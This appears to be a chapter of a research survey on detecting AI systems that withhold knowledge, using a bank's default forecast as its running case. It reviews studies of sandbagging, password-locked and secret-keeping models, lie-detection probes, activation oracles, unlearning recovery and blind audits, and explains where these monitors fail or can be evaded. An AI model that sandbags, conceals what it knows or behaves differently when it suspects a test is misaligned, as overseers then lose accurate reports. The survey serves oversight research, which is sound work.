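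Models trained to conceal a topic wrote less fluently and repeated themselves more, and the classifier was right at least 95% of the time with the main training method. Concealment by instruction was harder to detect. For models of about 7 to 12 billion parameters, the classifier was right at most 73% of the time, even when it had learned from the model it was judging. It usually failed when it judged a new model hiding a new topic. Ten computer-science students who judged versions of one small model were right 64% of the time about concealment by instruction. They were right 70% of the time about concealment by training, far less often than the classifier, and they often disagreed about individual texts.

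The classifier did no better than chance on Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5, though it was again trained on examples from the model it was tested on. It gave every text the same label, and a larger classifier didn't help. This could mean that large models leave no trace, or that this way of training a classifier can't detect a faint one.

The two studies appear to disagree about the effect of model size, mainly because they asked different questions. Holtzman and West found no leakage in Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, and 84% accuracy at 70 billion. Ashok and colleagues found that concealment became harder to detect as models grew. Holtzman and West's reader knew which word to look for and only had to match it to one of two stories. A larger model can work a word into a story in more ways, which gives such a reader more to find. Ashok and colleagues' classifier had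 to recognise concealment on any topic, with no second text for comparison.

That can't be the whole explanation, though. In another of Holtzman and West's tests, the reader saw two stories, one written with a secret word and one without, and had to pick the one with the secret without being told the word. It was right 80% of the time for Opus and 70 to 74% of the time for three other models. Seeing the stories in pairs probably helped. It probably also helped that the models chose their own subjects, since a model with no secret may use its usual plots. Ashok and colleagues gave their models a prompt for each story, which left less for a secret to influence.

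A bank investigating a particular miss has an easier task than an auditor who wants to know whether a model is hiding anything at all. The bank knows what conclusion the system would be hiding, and can compare the system's output with that of a copy that never saw the warnings.

### Detectors that learn the wrong difference

A classifier can score well on a concealment test without detecting concealment. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues (2026), in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, trained one to find sandbagging from numerical summaries of a model's answers. It caught 89% of the cases when the honest and deceptive answers came from a mixture of models, but only 2% when both kinds came from the same model. The classifier had learned to recognise each model's style, and it could separate two models' answers even when both were honest.

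The same study found a related fault in trusted monitoring, where a second model that the overseer trusts rates how suspicious an answer looks. The monitor rated wrong answers as more suspicious than right ones (correlation of −0.66 between correctness and suspicion). An overseer who investigates missed forecasts has selected answers that turned out badly, so this fault matters a great deal there. A monitor that has information about the default may rate the 4% forecast as suspicious for that reason alone. The bank should hide the outcome from the monitor and mix in forecasts for suppliers that survived.

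A consistency test did work to some extent. It asks each question in several versions and measures how far the answers differ. *Same Question, Different Lies* (2026), by the same team, compares a sandbagging model to an employee who underperforms to avoid extra work. Such an employee has to decide each time where to fail, and those decisions vary when the task is reworded, while someone who can't do the task fails in the same places every time. The test needs no training examples and no access to the model's internals. In the study of model identity, it caught 67% of sandbagging cases and wrongly flagged 5% of honest ones.

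If 2% of misses involve withholding, one flag from a test with these error rates would raise the chance that a given miss does to about 21%. If other evidence had already put that chance at 20%, a flag would raise it to 77%. But the error rates come from tests of ability, and the method assumes that a system that fails honestly gives stable answers. That assumption is doubtful for probabilities, since o1-mini failed more than half of its paraphrase checks without being told to hide anything. The false-alarm rate on forecasts could therefore be far above 5%. A system that reports the base rate for every hard question would also give stable answers, so the test would not flag it.

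Detectors trained on some kinds of lie have trouble with new kinds. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled answers from eight families of models in 12 settings. In many settings, they asked a question neutrally and then again under pressure, for instance with a threat to shut the model down if it played chess too well. They then trained Gemma 3 models to detect lies in transcripts. Training raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 for the kinds of lie used in training, but only to 0.70 to 0.75 for other kinds. Detectors trained on other lies were almost useless against sandbagging, the kind of lie most like a withheld forecast.

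Larger models did better without any training. Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 when asked whether a transcript contained a lie. Models were generally better at judging "the AI in this conversation" than at answering "Did you lie?" about themselves. These scores may overstate how well the method would work on a forecaster, because some of the transcripts included the instruction or threat that caused the lie, and a forecaster's log may contain nothing so obvious.

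*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested four lie detectors. All four worked better on more capable models when a prompt had requested the lies, but several were much less accurate on models that the researchers had trained to lie. A detector that does well on requested lies may therefore miss lying that a forecaster learned in training.

Hopkins and colleagues had particular trouble deciding what counted as a lie. GPT-5 changed about a quarter of the labels when it reviewed them with full information about each case. Some of the models had only been unsure. They sometimes switched towards a user's hint and sometimes away from it, but the original labels had counted every switch towards it as deception. A prompt can also change what a model takes to be true, so two conflicting answers may both be sincere. The bank can guard against mistaking uncertainty for deception by counting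 how often the direct forecast is above the implied probability as well as how often it is below. If it is above for 20 of the 50 comparison suppliers and below for 30, most of the apparent suppression in those 30 cases is probably ordinary inconsistency.

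## Reading the system's internal states

A system that adjusts all its answers to fit a false forecast may pass every test that relies on its outputs, but its activations may still differ from those of a system that knows nothing about the event. Psychologists use a similar idea to test people, who can deny knowing the details of a crime but find it harder to suppress a bodily reaction to them.

### A recognition test for people

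The Concealed Information Test consists of multiple-choice questions about details that only the culprit and the police should know. An examiner might ask whether the stolen item was a gold watch, a diamond ring or another piece of jewellery, while sensors record the suspect's sweating, breathing and heart rate. The wrong answers are plausible enough that an innocent person can't pick out the right one. People respond more strongly to things that mean something to them, so a suspect who keeps responding most strongly to the right answers probably recognises them.

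This design limits the risk to innocent people. With five options per question, someone who knows nothing has a one-in-five chance of responding most to the true detail, and about a one-in-3,000 chance of doing so on five questions in a row. Ordinary lie-detector tests, which ask suspects directly whether they committed the crime, lack this protection. As Ben-Shakhar explains in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* (2012), no bodily response is unique to lying, and an accusing question also agitates honest suspects.

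The test does well in laboratories. In 2003, Ben-Shakhar and Elaad combined 80 studies with 5,198 participants and found an average effect size of 1.55 for sweating. People who knew the details scored about 1.55 standard deviations higher than expected without that knowledge. If scores with and without the knowledge follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC is about 0.86. In studies where participants committed a mock crime, the effect size was 2.1, which gives an AUROC of about 0.93 on the same assumption. A later review that Ben-Shakhar summarises found effect sizes of 0.88 for heart rate and 2.55 for a brain-wave response called the P300, though a single laboratory produced 80% of the P300 studies.

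The test has done less well in real investigations. In two studies of Israeli police cases, it wrongly flagged only 2% and 5% of innocent suspects but missed 42% and 20% of guilty ones. The examiners asked each suspect only two or so questions and ran the test right after another polygraph test, which may have dulled the responses.

Japan is the only country where police routinely use the concealed information test. *The Current and Future Status of the Concealed Information Test* (Matsuda, Nittono and Allen, 2012) reports that about 100 trained examiners there give about 5,000 tests a year. Courts have accepted the results since the 1960s but seldom give them much weight. Examiners first show the suspect all the options and drop a question if the suspect points out the true detail. They report only whether the suspect recognises each detail, and leave the question of guilt to the investigators.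 In 38 cases where later inquiries confirmed that the suspect knew the details, sweating alone revealed recognition on 52.5% of the questions and pulse volume alone on 26.2%. Examiners combine several measures, which should reveal recognition more often.

The test has three weaknesses. Innocent people can learn details of the crime from the press or police interviews, and recognition doesn't reveal where a memory came from. Geven, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues (2019), in *It's a match!?*, consider asking about more specific details as a partial remedy. For example, if the public knows that the culprit escaped in a car, the examiner can ask about the make. But guilty people may not remember such specifics. Within a week or two of a mock crime, participants forget some minor details, such as a picture on the wall, although they still respond to the weapon. Suspects can also fake responses to the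 decoys, for example by biting their tongue or recalling an emotional memory. In one brain-scanning study, such tactics cut detection from 100% to 33%.

### The same test inside a language model

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted the test to read a model's activations instead of a person's bodily responses. The method, called Probe of Internal Recognition, needs white-box access and a question with several candidate answers.

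The first step is to find what recognition looks like in a given model. Dingeto collects questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to conceal anything, and records the activations at the last token of each option. For each question, the average for the wrong options is subtracted from the activations for the right one. Averaging these differences gives the recognition direction, w:

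w = average over known questions of (x_right − average x_wrong)

Each x is a long list of numbers, and so is w. The next step is to score every option j of a new question by how far its activations point in that direction:

r_j = x_j · w

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. The option with the highest score is the one the model is taken to recognise. The last step compares this option with the answer the model gave:

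D = r_recognised − r_given

Suppose four possible lenders score 1.8, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2. D is 1.5 if the model names the second lender and zero if it names the first. To calculate D, Dingeto takes the direction from a copy of the model saved before it was trained to hide answers.

Dingeto first told eight models from five families to give wrong answers on purpose. The method identified the hidden answer 70 to 87% of the time. On questions the models couldn't answer, it picked the right option 28 to 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. The method also worked on models trained to hide answers, including two built by other researchers. One of those two answered properly only when given a password, and the method identified its hidden answers 93% of the time.

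Unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge, instead lowered recognition in Google's Gemma 2 9B from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for questions the model had never known. The method can therefore distinguish a model that hides an answer from one that can no longer access it. But a low reading doesn't show that the knowledge is permanently gone, because a little further training can restore some of what unlearning removes.

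One control makes these results more convincing. With only two options, a probe can find the hidden answer by detecting which option the model is about to give and choosing the other. Such a probe scored 0.985, but it fell to chance when Dingeto trained it on honest answers and tested it on concealed ones. The recognition method passed the same test. Dingeto also added the recognition direction to the activations for a wrong option, and Gemma then chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. The model therefore seems to use this information when it answers, although adding the direction usually didn't change its choice.

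### How much a positive reading is worth

Dingeto measured how well D separates answers a model hides from answers it never had, and compared D with a detector that uses only the model's outputs, such as how evenly the model spreads its probability over the options.

| Model that hides answers | AUROC from activations | AUROC from outputs | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to answer wrongly unless it sees a trigger | 0.72 | 0.65 | not given |
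| Needs a password to answer properly | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Blocked by a safety method called circuit-breaking | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

White-box access added little for the last two models because they gave their wrong answers with low confidence, which can be detected from their outputs. White-box access matters more when a model conceals an answer by confidently giving a false one. In a separate test on Gemma, the AUROC of the output-based detector fell from 0.99 to 0.68 as the false answers became more confident, while that of the activation-based detector stayed near 0.95. That test compared concealed answers with honest ones to the same questions, which is easier than distinguishing concealment from ignorance.

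An AUROC of 0.72 to 0.89 is too low to settle a single case. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector set to wrongly flag 5% of cases of ignorance would catch about 20% of cases of withholding at an AUROC of 0.72 and 54% at 0.89. If other evidence puts the chance of withholding at 20%, a positive reading would raise it to 50% with the weaker detector and 73% with the stronger. If the chance starts at 2%, a positive reading would raise it to 8% and 18%.

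The method also needs a list of candidate answers. Dingeto partly overcame this for free-form trivia questions by using answers sampled from the model as candidates. The method then found the hidden answer 74% of the time, compared with 68% for a comparison using only the candidates' text. The detector needs the earlier copy of the model, which customers of a closed system won't have. It can't distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge the model never held, and a model can be trained to evade it.

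### What a truth probe detects

Dingeto's method is one of a family of probes designed to detect from a model's activations whether a statement is true or whether the model is being deceptive. Researchers have repeatedly found that simple probes can recover a right answer from a model that gives a wrong one. Showing that a probe detects what the model believes is harder, because truth correlates with many other properties of a text.

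The problem is worst for probes trained without labels. Burns and colleagues proposed one that looks for a feature whose values for a statement and its negation are logically consistent, as probabilities of truth should be. Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, questioned whether such methods find knowledge or only the most salient feature of the text. Many features reverse when a statement is negated. If the trade press is pessimistic about a supplier, whether a journalist believes a statement about that supplier reverses in the same way as whether the statement is true, so a probe could track either.

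Dingeto compares options within one question, so that anything all the options share cancels out. The right option may still sound more plausible than the others. To check this, Dingeto tried to pick the right answer from the text of the options alone. For the first model in the table, this worked 30% of the time, while reading the activations revealed the hidden answer 82% of the time, so plausibility explains little of that result. It may explain much of the free-form result, where the gap was only six points.

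Probes trained on labelled true and false statements have a related weakness. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), which used such probes on models playing characters from other eras, acknowledges that they may track how coherent or likely a statement is. This would be a serious flaw for a bank. Most suppliers don't default, so "this supplier will survive" sounds likely whatever the model has concluded about that company.

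### A reader that repeats what overseers believe

Even a probe trained on perfect labels may learn the wrong thing. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture still looks fine. To predict that picture correctly, the system has to represent the tampering internally. The overseers want to train a "reporter", an added part of the network that uses these internal representations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

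The overseers can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer themselves. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well on those cases. One, the direct translator, puts what the system represents into human terms. The other, the human simulator, predicts what a person who saw the video would believe and reports that. Their answers differ only when a tampered camera would fool the person, which is when the overseers need the reporter. If the training labels contain human mistakes, the simulator fits them better than the translator does, because it reproduces the mistakes.

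A bank could face the same problem if it trained a model to read the forecaster's activations, using past suppliers whose troubles its analysts understood. Suppose the forecaster then detected a warning sign that the analysts would have missed. A direct translator would report it, but a human simulator would report that the supplier looks sound, and the bank would conclude that the forecaster had detected no trouble.

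Dingeto's recognition direction is open to a version of this objection because it comes from exam questions with known answers. On such questions, the answer the model believes is nearly always the one an examiner would accept. Questions where the answer key is wrong but the model believes the correct answer would help to separate the two.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since turned the argument into a theorem. Their example is an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers can check its answers about those but not about sunshine, which nobody measured. The researchers prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem doesn't show how often such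 training fails in practice, and it doesn't rule out methods that use internal states.

But a reporter can use the system's internal state without revealing what it means. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers change when the internal state changes, since a human simulator would seem to have no use for that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A simulator could use the state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories a person would find believable, so its answers would still change with the state.

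The more recent *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under oversight that ranges from weak to strong, then asking it in use to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This could help if the model generalizes correctly to an evaluator better than any in its training, but that again depends on whether the model would withhold what it knows.

### Putting activations into words

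A probe tests for one thing that its designers chose in advance, whereas an activation oracle is a language model trained to answer any question about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) insert the activations into the oracle's prompt as if they were words and add a question in plain English. They trained their oracles on about a million examples of tasks such as predicting the text before or after the point where the activations came from.

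They then tried the oracles on models trained to keep secrets. Some of these models gave hints about a word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method for reading internal states. On models that followed hidden instructions without revealing them, the figures were 59% and 52%. But on one of the three kinds of secret, a method that used only the model's outputs did better than the oracle.

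In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) ran a test similar to the bank's problem. They gave a model either a complete arithmetic problem or one with a necessary number missing, and found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that occurred in its reasoning on both versions. The oracle received the activations for these phrases and had to say whether information was missing. It gave the same answer for both versions on 53 of the 54 phrases, and never correctly identified what was missing. It also reported missing information 59% of the time when the problem was complete.

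An oracle may also answer from its own knowledge. Developers usually build it from a copy of the model it examines, so it was trained on the same data. When the team asked about topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. A bank that asks an oracle "Does the model know that this supplier is in trouble?" could therefore get the oracle's own assessment of the supplier.

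Using a copy can also cause the opposite error. *When activation oracles learn not to read* reports that an oracle built from a secret-keeping model rarely recovers that model's secret word, and *Activation oracles significantly underperform* describes a similar failure with hidden quirks. The bank would need an oracle built from a version of the model without the suspected habit, but may not know when the habit began.

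Some of these faults are already smaller. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved the training data and other parts of the method, and raised the score on their test for invented details from 68.8% to 84.6% (higher is better). Repeating the question also helps. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Accuracy rose to 94.3% when at least eight of ten answers agreed, but that happened in only 19.4% of cases. The older oracles also tended to answer "no" to everything. On one task this made their accuracy no better than chance, although the strength of the "no" still separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.83.

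Anthropic has developed a related tool that doesn't need a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilt version accurate:

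error = average of ‖h − h′‖²

Here h is the original activation and h′ the rebuilt one. The finished tools recovered 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

One of their cases resembles a forecaster ignoring a document. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator and then relied on its own answer, and a separate method for tracing influence inside the network gave the same result. References to deception appeared only when the model wrote the answer. The researchers read this as the model registering the discrepancy, not as a plan to deceive.

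The tool can also detect when the model suspects a test but doesn't say so. The team applied it to 16 sets of test questions and to ordinary use. It suggested that the model suspected a test in 4% of ordinary coding sessions, which the team took as the noise level. The rate exceeded 5% on ten of the 16 tests, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its output. An overseer who changes the stakes in a prompt could use the tool to check whether the forecaster suspected a test.

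Individual statements in the descriptions are often false. For example, when the model read a text about Korean history, the tool named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. General themes are more reliable than details, and a claim that recurs over several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. The researchers found this by checking claims about the text the model had read, but they couldn't check claims about what the model was thinking in the same way.

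### Why a forecast is harder to read than a fact

Dingeto tested only factual questions, so applying the method to forecasts is an inference. When the bank's system gave its 4% forecast, the supplier hadn't defaulted, so the system had no outcome to recognise. If the bank offered "default" and "no default" as options, "no default" should score higher whether the system's working estimate was 4% or 15%, because survival is more likely in both cases. The test therefore can't distinguish between the two estimates, which is what the bank needs it to do.

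In one experiment, the Concealed Information Test worked about as well on participants who had only planned a mock crime as on those who had committed one. That result doesn't show that the test would work on a forecaster, because planners already have the details in memory. A forecaster doesn't plan the default, and the only thing it could hold in advance is its own estimate.

The bank could try to find that estimate by offering the model 4%, 15%, 30% and 60% as options. It would first need examples of the model's internal states when it recognises an estimate, and the obvious source is forecasts the model made with nothing at stake. But a direction learned from those forecasts might only indicate which number the model is about to state, the same error that produced the misleading 0.985. Researchers would have to test the method on a model known to understate its forecasts before a bank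 could rely on it.

In forecasting, unlike in the diamond vault example, the truth eventually becomes known. A bank can therefore train a reader on settled cases, as Sarfati and colleagues did with their probe, instead of on its analysts' opinions. But such a reader learns to predict outcomes, not to report what the model concluded. Suppose the activations represent both the pledged invoices and the lost contract, but the model never connected them. A reader trained on thousands of past defaults might connect them itself and give 20%. The bank would then mistake the model's failure to connect them for withholding.

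### Testing for the two supplier documents

The recognition test works much better on the evidence than on the outcome. Both documents existed before the forecast, and each contains details that the model either took in or didn't. The bank should first ask the model for those details directly, because a correct answer makes the internal test unnecessary. If the model answers wrongly or says it doesn't know, the bank can write five questions with four options each, on details such as the new lender's name, the filing date and the factory that lost the contract. Exact details are better than general ones because a model could guess that a struggling supplier had borrowed against its invoices.

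If recognition works as well here as it did in Gemma, at 85% per question, a model that took in the details would pass at least four of the five questions about 84% of the time. A model that didn't take them in, and scored 35% per question, would do so about 5% of the time. These figures treat the questions as independent, but questions about one document probably aren't. They also come from facts learned in training, and a fact the model has just read in a long prompt may leave a different trace.

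For comparison, the bank should run the questions with the documents removed from the prompt, and it should also ask about harmless details from the same file, such as a warehouse address.

| Result | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| The model recognises neither the warnings nor the harmless details | It took in little of the file, or the test doesn't work on facts from a prompt |
| It recognises the harmless details but not the warnings | The warnings didn't register, which amounts to ignorance, unless the model can evade the test |
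| It recognises the warnings but denies knowing them | It is withholding evidence, whatever it concluded about the default |
| It recognises the warnings even without the documents | It learned them in training, or the decoys are too easy to rule out |

If the model readily states the warnings, the bank still has to determine whether it failed to connect them or withheld the conclusion. Asking the model whether the two facts together make a default likely doesn't settle this, because the question may prompt it to connect them.

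A tool like Anthropic's avoids that problem because it can work on the original forecast without adding a question. The bank can rerun the same version of the model on the saved prompt and answer, then read the tool's descriptions at the point where the model wrote "4%". A mention of default would mean little, because the forecast was about default. Repeated references to keeping the number low or avoiding a review would be more informative, provided they were rarer for comparable suppliers whose prompts contained the same review rule.

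## Retraining and blind audits of models with known secrets

An overseer who can train a model further can test for withholding without reading its activations. A small amount of training that contains no facts about the failed supplier can't teach the model about that supplier, so a much higher forecast afterwards suggests that the model already had the information it needed. But training can also improve a model's reasoning or show it what kind of answer the trainer wants, so an honest model's forecast may change too.

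To find out how often such tests go wrong, researchers need models whose secrets they already know. They create these models, called model organisms, by planting a fault or a piece of hidden knowledge, then check whether the test finds it.

### Training on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether unlearning erases facts or only makes them harder to access. Earlier researchers had retrained models on some of the unlearned facts and measured how quickly accuracy returned. That method can't distinguish the two possibilities, because retraining may teach the facts again. Deeb and Roger instead split the unlearned facts into two unrelated groups, trained the model on one and tested it only on the other. Knowing the year of one historical event doesn't reveal the year of another, so any improvement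 on the tested facts should come from what the model had kept.

They applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, a small open model. They then retrained it on 628 multiple-choice questions and tested it on 157 others. To measure the result, they put the original model through the same retraining:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after retraining

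For facts from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods, so the methods had mostly hidden the facts. The measure somewhat overstates recovery, because a model that had forgotten everything would still guess some answers correctly. With four options and an original accuracy of 80%, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 31%.

Deeb and Roger also retrained a model that had never seen the tested facts, the birth years of invented people. Its best accuracy was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A bank would need the same control, because it shows how much a model can learn from the retraining itself.

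The researchers also taught a model the invented birth years and then tried to remove them. For two of the three unlearning methods, recovery rates after retraining were below 35%. The researchers suspect that facts learned late in training are less deeply embedded and easier to erase. In a harder test, they hid some people's birth years while leaving others accessible, and made sure the hidden years stayed in the weights. Retraining raised accuracy on the hidden years from 35% to 83%.

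A failed recovery is weaker evidence than a successful one, because retraining on some facts may leave others hidden if the model hides each fact in a different part of the network.

Newer unlearning methods withstand retraining better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes an addition to existing methods that lowers accuracy after retraining, even when the versions with and without it seemed to have forgotten equally well beforehand. In an example from *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025), retraining restored a person's birth year after unlearning with three older methods, but not with a new one. Facts can also be recovered without retraining. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that on most of the models it tested, questions needing several steps of reasoning recovered more of the supposedly erased knowledge than direct questions did.

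How much retraining recovers also depends on the text used. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), text with the same sentence structure as the forgotten material restored it almost completely after about 24 training steps, while text phrased like the test questions had a much weaker effect. A bank that retrained its forecaster on the wrong kind of text could wrongly conclude that the model had nothing to recover.

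Retraining could also lead an auditor to mistake ignorance for withholding. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), which studies models of linked facts instead of language models, compares each unlearned model with one that never had the deleted facts. Even the second model learns some of those facts during later training, because the remaining facts imply them. An ignorant forecaster could likewise raise its forecast after retraining by working out more from what it already knew.

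### Adding noise to the weights

Another test needs no training examples. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added random numbers to models' weights. This noise normally damages a model's abilities and lowers its score. In a model that underperforms on purpose, the noise sometimes disrupts whatever makes it fail before it disrupts the ability itself, and the score rises.

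The researchers tried about 100 strengths of noise with five random draws each, and calculated

improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise

The average ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for honest models and between 1.18 and 10.3 for models the researchers had told or trained to underperform. A simple classifier that used only this ratio was right 96.2% of the time on models that were not in its training data.

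One case came closer to strategic withholding. The researchers asked the model Mistral Large to do its best on mathematics problems, but also gave it a note saying it would not be deployed if it scored above a threshold. It solved 66.6% of 30 problems, while two of the noisy versions solved all 30. The original model sometimes cited the threshold as its reason for answering wrongly, but those two noisy versions never mentioned the note.

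Part of the difference in ratios comes from the starting scores. A model that already scores 95% can't have a ratio above about 1.05, while one that deliberately scores 20% can have a ratio as high as 5. The ratio also uses the best of hundreds of scores, so chance raises it for every model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports a much weaker effect in models trained to underperform. Their average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where they held back and 1.04 on tasks where they didn't.

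Noise could easily mislead a bank, because a model damaged by noise may give less extreme probabilities. Suppose noise moves every default forecast from 4% to 30%. The squared error for the failed supplier improves from 0.92 to 0.49, which looks like recovered knowledge. But if one supplier in 25 defaults, the average Brier score across all suppliers worsens from 0.038 to 0.106. The bank would also have to test the noisy model on suppliers that survived.

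### A blind audit of five models

In the tests above, the researchers knew which models were holding back. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* tested how investigators would manage without that knowledge. The UK's AI Security Institute set two teams of researchers against each other, and one team prepared five models. Three were honest, and two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A referee could use the password to confirm that those two models had the ability they were hiding.

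The investigators did not know which models were sandbagging or how many. They had to assign each model a probability of sandbagging. To win, they had to give at least 90% to both sandbagging models and at most 50% to every honest one. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, change prompts and use probes. In the second, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models.

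| Model | What it was | Stated chance of sandbagging, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on one task, a set of hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The investigators were right about one model (Oak) in the first phase and two (Cedar and Maple) in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would have given 2.5 right answers on average. Their probabilities had a Brier score of 0.63 in the first phase and 0.45 in the second, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. But the rules rewarded high numbers, and according to the paper, the investigators probably exaggerated their confidence to win.

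Reading transcripts misled the investigators. An AI agent that helped with the reading flagged Baobab's 49.9% accuracy on a science test as a possible deliberate attempt to look neither weak nor strong. Changing the prompts didn't help either, because it often raised honest models' scores as much as sandbagging models' scores. A deception probe gave high readings on Cedar, but the investigators didn't trust the probe enough to act on them, and they called Cedar the only model that should be deployed.

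Yew was in effect a copy of the small model that the investigators used as their trusted reference. They had expected Yew to be more capable, so its ordinary failures looked deliberate. A bank that starts its investigation from a default and a log full of warnings risks making the same error.

Training was the most useful method. For each task they had time to cover, the investigators trained the model repeatedly on one correct worked answer from Claude Opus. They adapted this method from *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues), which studied when training brings out abilities that a model hides. One example was enough to raise Cedar's scores above the level its password unlocked.

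The investigators ran out of time before they could train any model on the hacking exercises, the only task on which Oak held back, and they never trained Yew. After the game, the researchers found that training on one example would have raised Oak's score on those exercises by about 35 percentage points. With more time, the investigators would probably have caught Oak and become less suspicious of Yew.

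Honest models also improved, though. Training on one example raised Baobab's score on the science test by 10 points, so the investigators kept suspecting it. It also raised the reference model's score on a reasoning test by 10 points. On noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100%, because their opponent always played the same way and the training example gave away a sequence of moves that worked.

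### Why removing concealment is easier than proving it

A developer who only wants good work can train every model on correct examples without knowing which models were holding back. But an investigator has to explain why a model improved after this training. The model may have stopped hiding an ability, learned something new, understood the required format or begun using a better approach.

The size of the improvement doesn't settle this. Oak gained about 35 points on the hacking exercises, but its password raised its score by only 13, so most of the gain was not hidden ability that the password could unlock. The investigators also kept the stage of training with the largest improvement, which inflates the gain for both honest and dishonest models.

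Training on one task and testing on another gives a less direct hint of the right answer. This worked for Cedar, which gained 17 points on the hacking exercises after training on a science question, but not for Oak. The honest reference model also gained 10 points on the reasoning test after training on a programming task, so an improvement that carries over to other tasks doesn't prove concealment either.

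The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that detection still matters, because a model that sandbags may deceive people in other ways. Detection also matters to a bank because retraining may improve the next forecast but doesn't show whether the bank can trust the thousands of forecasts it has already used.

The audit is too small to give reliable error rates. It included only two sandbagging models, both built from Llama 3.3 70B. If a method succeeds on both, its true success rate could still be as low as 16%. Both models were also trained directly to sandbag. A model that developed its own reasons to hold back might resist retraining, or might be easier to catch through its reasoning trace. All the tasks had clear right answers, unlike an individual forecast.

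*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, a later paper, describes attempts to restore the abilities of sandbagging models when their overseers are less capable than they are. Training the models to imitate a weaker model's answers stopped the deliberate failures, and rewarding good answers then restored most of their ability. Rewards alone rarely worked, because the models learned to produce convincing wrong answers.

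The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* reports that ten verified examples recovered 83 to 99% of performance, and the two-step method recovered 88 to 99%. But when the model could tell training from real use, recovery with the weakest overseer fell from 88 to 36% in mathematics and from 99 to 60% in science. Such a model can perform well during training and then resume holding back afterwards.

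### Models that use a secret and deny it

Withholding a warning is more like keeping a secret than failing a test. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to act on a piece of knowledge while denying they had it. A smaller language model, the auditor, then used various tools to try to guess the secret.

| The model's secret | Forcing the start of an answer, or having the model write the user's message | Reading internal states |
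|---|---|---|
| The user's gender, which shaped its advice | Over 90% success | Helped, but less |
| An encoded instruction in the prompt | Over 90% success | Helped, but less |
| A word that it could only hint at | Largely ineffective | Largely ineffective |

These results come from questions that asked for the secret directly. In one technique, the researchers wrote the opening words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. In another, they had the model write the user's next message, where its training to keep the secret as an assistant seemed to have less effect. Neither technique requires access to the model's internals, but the customer has to be able to write part of the model's reply or have it continue the user's message, which not every provider allows.

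The secret word was harder to extract because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Asking for it in another language improved the results. Adding noise to the activations barely helped with any of the secrets.

Reading internal states worked better when the model was using its secret to answer an ordinary question than when the researchers asked about the secret. A model can refuse a direct question without recalling the secret, so its internal states may show no trace of it. A bank should therefore examine its model's internal states while the model is making its forecast about the supplier, rather than while it is answering a question like "Are you hiding anything?"

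An early draft of the study greatly overstated how well the internal methods worked. The researchers had trained two kinds of model almost entirely on material related to the secret, which left unusually strong traces in the activations. The results weakened after they mixed unrelated conversations into the training data. Someone who tests a detector on a narrowly trained model may therefore overestimate how well it would work on a forecaster.

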